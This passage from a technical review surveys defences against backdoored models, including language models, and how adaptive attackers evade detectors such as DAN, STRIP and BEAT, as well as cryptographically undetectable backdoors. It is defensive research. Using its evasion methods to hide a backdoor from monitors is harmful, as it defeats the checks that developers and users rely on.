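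*TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a defence built to withstand adaptive attacks, reports that such attacks also weaken SCAn, STRIP and TeCo, which check a deployed model's inputs. SCAn separates inputs by their features, STRIP by the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and TeCo by how consistent predictions remain when the image is corrupted. An attacker can therefore target detectors that measure the model's behaviour as well as those that use features.

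Defences can sometimes still separate triggered inputs from clean ones when an attacker trains the model to hide the difference. DAN, which examines every layer, caught about 90% or more of triggered inputs when its developers trained models this way.

### The mystery-shopping test

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, gave the attacker full knowledge of their detector. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority anonymously orders a model from a training service and checks it for a semantic backdoor, which responds to a whole category of natural images instead of a fixed pattern. One of their models classifies fruit and vegetables as horses.

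The authority supplies the training data and the recipe, so it can train reference models of its own, usually 14 clean and 14 backdoored. It then takes the following steps:

1. It runs a set of images through the provider's model and a clean reference model, and measures the cosine distance between their logits for each image.
2. It takes the standard deviation of these distances as the distance between the two models.
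3. It scores the provider's model by its median distance from all the clean reference models.
4. It flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the reference models.

The researchers measure success by Youden's $J$, which is the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The researchers compared several sets of images for the first step. The simplest is the ordinary test set. Another consists of inverted images, which an algorithm generates so that the provider's model confidently assigns them to a class even though their features are unusual for that class. For the backdoored horse model, the algorithm produced images resembling fruit.

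In the adaptive test, the provider trains the backdoored model to keep its logits on clean images close to those of a clean model. This targets the distance the authority measures. Berta and colleagues tried five strengths of concealment. The strongest also made the backdoor harder to trigger, so they focused on models with an attack success rate of at least 25%.

The next table shows $J$ for ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The last two columns come from a mixed test on 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of which were backdoored with the adaptive attack.

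| Images used | Ordinary backdoors only | Mixed test, 28 reference models | Mixed test, 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Without the adaptive test, the authority would have chosen the ordinary test images, which sorted every model correctly, but inverted images work better against a provider who knows the method. ULP, the best of the earlier detectors in the mixed test, had a $J$ of 0.28, and K-Arm did no better than guessing.

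A $J$ of 0.72 corresponds to 43 correct decisions out of 50, compared with 37 for the ordinary test images. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.85. The mixed test left out the two strongest levels of concealment, and the 180 reference models included examples of the same adaptive attack. However, inverted images also worked well in a separate experiment where the authority set its threshold using only ordinary backdoors. Berta and colleagues describe their attack as a best effort and accept that someone may find a better one.

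The method takes about 100 times as much compute as training one model, but the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret. A developer who pays a service to train a teacher could also use the method, but one who downloads a finished teacher usually can't, because training reference models requires the teacher's original data and recipe.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

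When a detector fails to find a backdoor, a better one might still succeed, but this is not true for every model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious supplier can backdoor some models so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from honest ones without a secret key, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The supplier can use the key to change the model's prediction on any input by altering the input slightly.

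The proof's scope depends on the tester's access to the model. If the tester can only query the model, the proof applies to any classifier, and the tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the key holder can produce.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for only two simple kinds of model when the tester can see all the weights and the training data. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights that training does not change. One, random Fourier features, applies a cosine to each feature, and the other uses the ReLU function. The supplier follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs don't cover deep classifiers or language models that learn all their layers by gradient descent.

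*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can then detect the backdoor only slightly better than by guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Here, though, the key lets the supplier find pairs of distinct inputs with nearly the same output. This could hide a harmful input from a filter, but it doesn't let the supplier choose the model's answer.

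They also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. Its backdoor is undetectable but gives the key holder no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues showed that this construction works in ordinary scientific software. In their main experiment, the real key changed 86.9% of predictions, while a random key changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. After they adjusted one parameter, the real key changed between 99.8% and 99.9% of predictions. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Six statistical tests of the models' weights and behaviour found no difference between the two.

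The experiment shows that the backdoor is practical to build, but adds little evidence that it is undetectable. Collins and colleagues checked their tests by comparing two clean models and again found no difference, but this comparison can't show whether the tests are sensitive enough to detect a backdoor. A better control would have been a cruder backdoor that the tests should detect. They acknowledge that their models may be too small for the cryptographic assumption to apply. They did not try a detector that bases its queries on earlier answers, or test whether the backdoor survives further training or added noise.

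### What the theory implies for distillation

The guarantee for query access implies that a student can't inherit the backdoor if it is distilled from the teacher's outputs on inputs made without the attacker's key. If no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored and original teachers differ, the student will almost certainly receive the same targets from both. A backdoor that does pass to the student through outputs on ordinary inputs must change some of those outputs, as De Muri and colleagues' composite triggers do. A tester with a clean version of the same teacher could in principle measure the change, but developers rarely have one.

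This argument follows from the definition, but nobody appears to have tested it on student models. It doesn't extend to feature-based distillation, because the guarantee doesn't cover the activations that the student copies.

An attacker who can only poison data has even less scope to hide a backdoor with cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned from those examples which inputs count as triggered. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor.

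Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models sorted 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

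The defender in this result already has labelled triggered examples, which a developer lacks. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with Piccolo, a method that reconstructs triggers from a model. For triggers that required several strings to appear together, this worked for up to eight strings, though it usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

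The theorem doesn't apply to a supplier who edits the teacher's weights or tampers with its random numbers, so it offers more reassurance about a poisoned corpus than about a malicious supplier.

### Designing defences that adapt

A defence is harder to plan against when it is fitted to each model or input, as RobustKD's mask and the per-token gate in Difference Gated Distillation are. But if the fitting procedure is public, the attacker can run it too. The attack success rate on RobustKD's student roughly doubled when the attacker prepared for the defence, and the gate has no results against adaptive attackers. Keeping the defender's clean data secret would stop the attacker from reproducing the exact fit, but how much this helps is untested.

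Combining several statistics or layers forces the attacker to evade all of them at once. DAN's adaptive test supports this for the layers of one language model. Combining detectors that measure different things, such as feature distance and the effect of rewording an input, is only a proposal so far. Adding checks also increases the false alarm rate. If three independent checks each flag 5% of clean inputs, together they flag $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$. To keep the total at 5%, each check may flag only 1.7%, so it will miss more triggered inputs.

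A defender can also make random choices that the attacker can't predict. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, which protects a language model against backdoors that make it answer harmful requests. BEAT combines each input with a harmful request, called a probe, and checks whether the model still refuses the probe. When the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to keep refusing it, BEAT's probability of ranking a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Against another adaptive attack, that probability was 99.69%.

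The paper calls the first attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. This is plausible, since an attacker who trained the model to refuse every possible probe would also disable the backdoor. But a secret probe needs its own test, in which the attacker trains against many probes and the defender then draws a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input removes any backdoor, even an undetectable one, whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and adding more noise to counter them lowers accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the service used them. This would block their backdoor constructions that tamper with randomness,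 but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the method doesn't help a developer who downloads a finished teacher.

Finally, developers can revise a defence whenever an attack succeeds. LFPD is one such revision. Its developers measured how well it stops the attacks that prompted it, but not how well it stops new ones. A sensible routine would be to keep every successful attack, rerun them all after each change, and have someone outside the team design a new attack on the revised version. Nobody appears to have measured how much safer a defence becomes after several such rounds.

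### Which defences have faced an informed attacker

The table lists tests of the main defences against attackers who knew them. In every test, the people who proposed the defence also designed the attack, and they had little incentive to find the strongest attack. "None cited" means the studies cited here contain no such test, though one may exist elsewhere.

For detectors that block inputs, the table gives the share of triggered inputs missed, which is the highest ASR that could remain. Detectors that scan whole models do not lower ASR, so the table gives the share of backdoored models missed, or $J$. All figures except $J$ are percentages.

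| Defence | Who tested it against an informed attacker | ASR left in that test | ASR left against other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustKD | Chen and colleagues | 12.9–19.4 | 3.3–13.3 for the same students |
| Decoy shortcuts | *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | 0 | – |
| DAN | Chen, Yang and colleagues | Up to 10.2 missed | Up to 0.3 missed for the same attacks |
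| Layer-wise feature analysis | Jebreel and colleagues | No figure; detection fell slightly | 0–1.9 missed on average |
| SCALE-UP | Guo, Li and colleagues | No figure; detection near chance | – |
| BEAT | *Probe before You Talk* | No figure; detection below chance if the probe is known | – |
| DFBScanner | Yu and colleagues | 88–97.5 of models missed | 1–12 of models missed on the same datasets |
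| Mystery shopping, inverted images | Berta and colleagues | $J$ = 0.72 in the mixed test | $J$ = 0.86 |
| Reading trigger tokens from weights | Khilar | All 16 models missed | None of 14 models missed |
| LFPD | Nobody; Guo, Demontis and colleagues used older adaptive attacks | Unknown | 0.1–6.3 |
| Difference Gated Distillation | Nobody | Unknown | 15.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation | None cited | Unknown | 11.1 on average |
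| Lazy Defense | None cited | Unknown | 0.3–69.5 |
| NAD, then distillation | None cited | Unknown | 3–10 for weak triggers, 89–99.9 for SCAR |
| Fine-pruning, then distillation | None cited | Unknown | 97–99.5 for SCAR |
| NT-ML | None cited | Unknown | 3.3 on average for CIFAR-10, without distillation |
| BeDKD | None cited | Unknown | Below 2 on average, without distillation |
| SCR | None cited | Unknown | Below 1 on average, without distillation |
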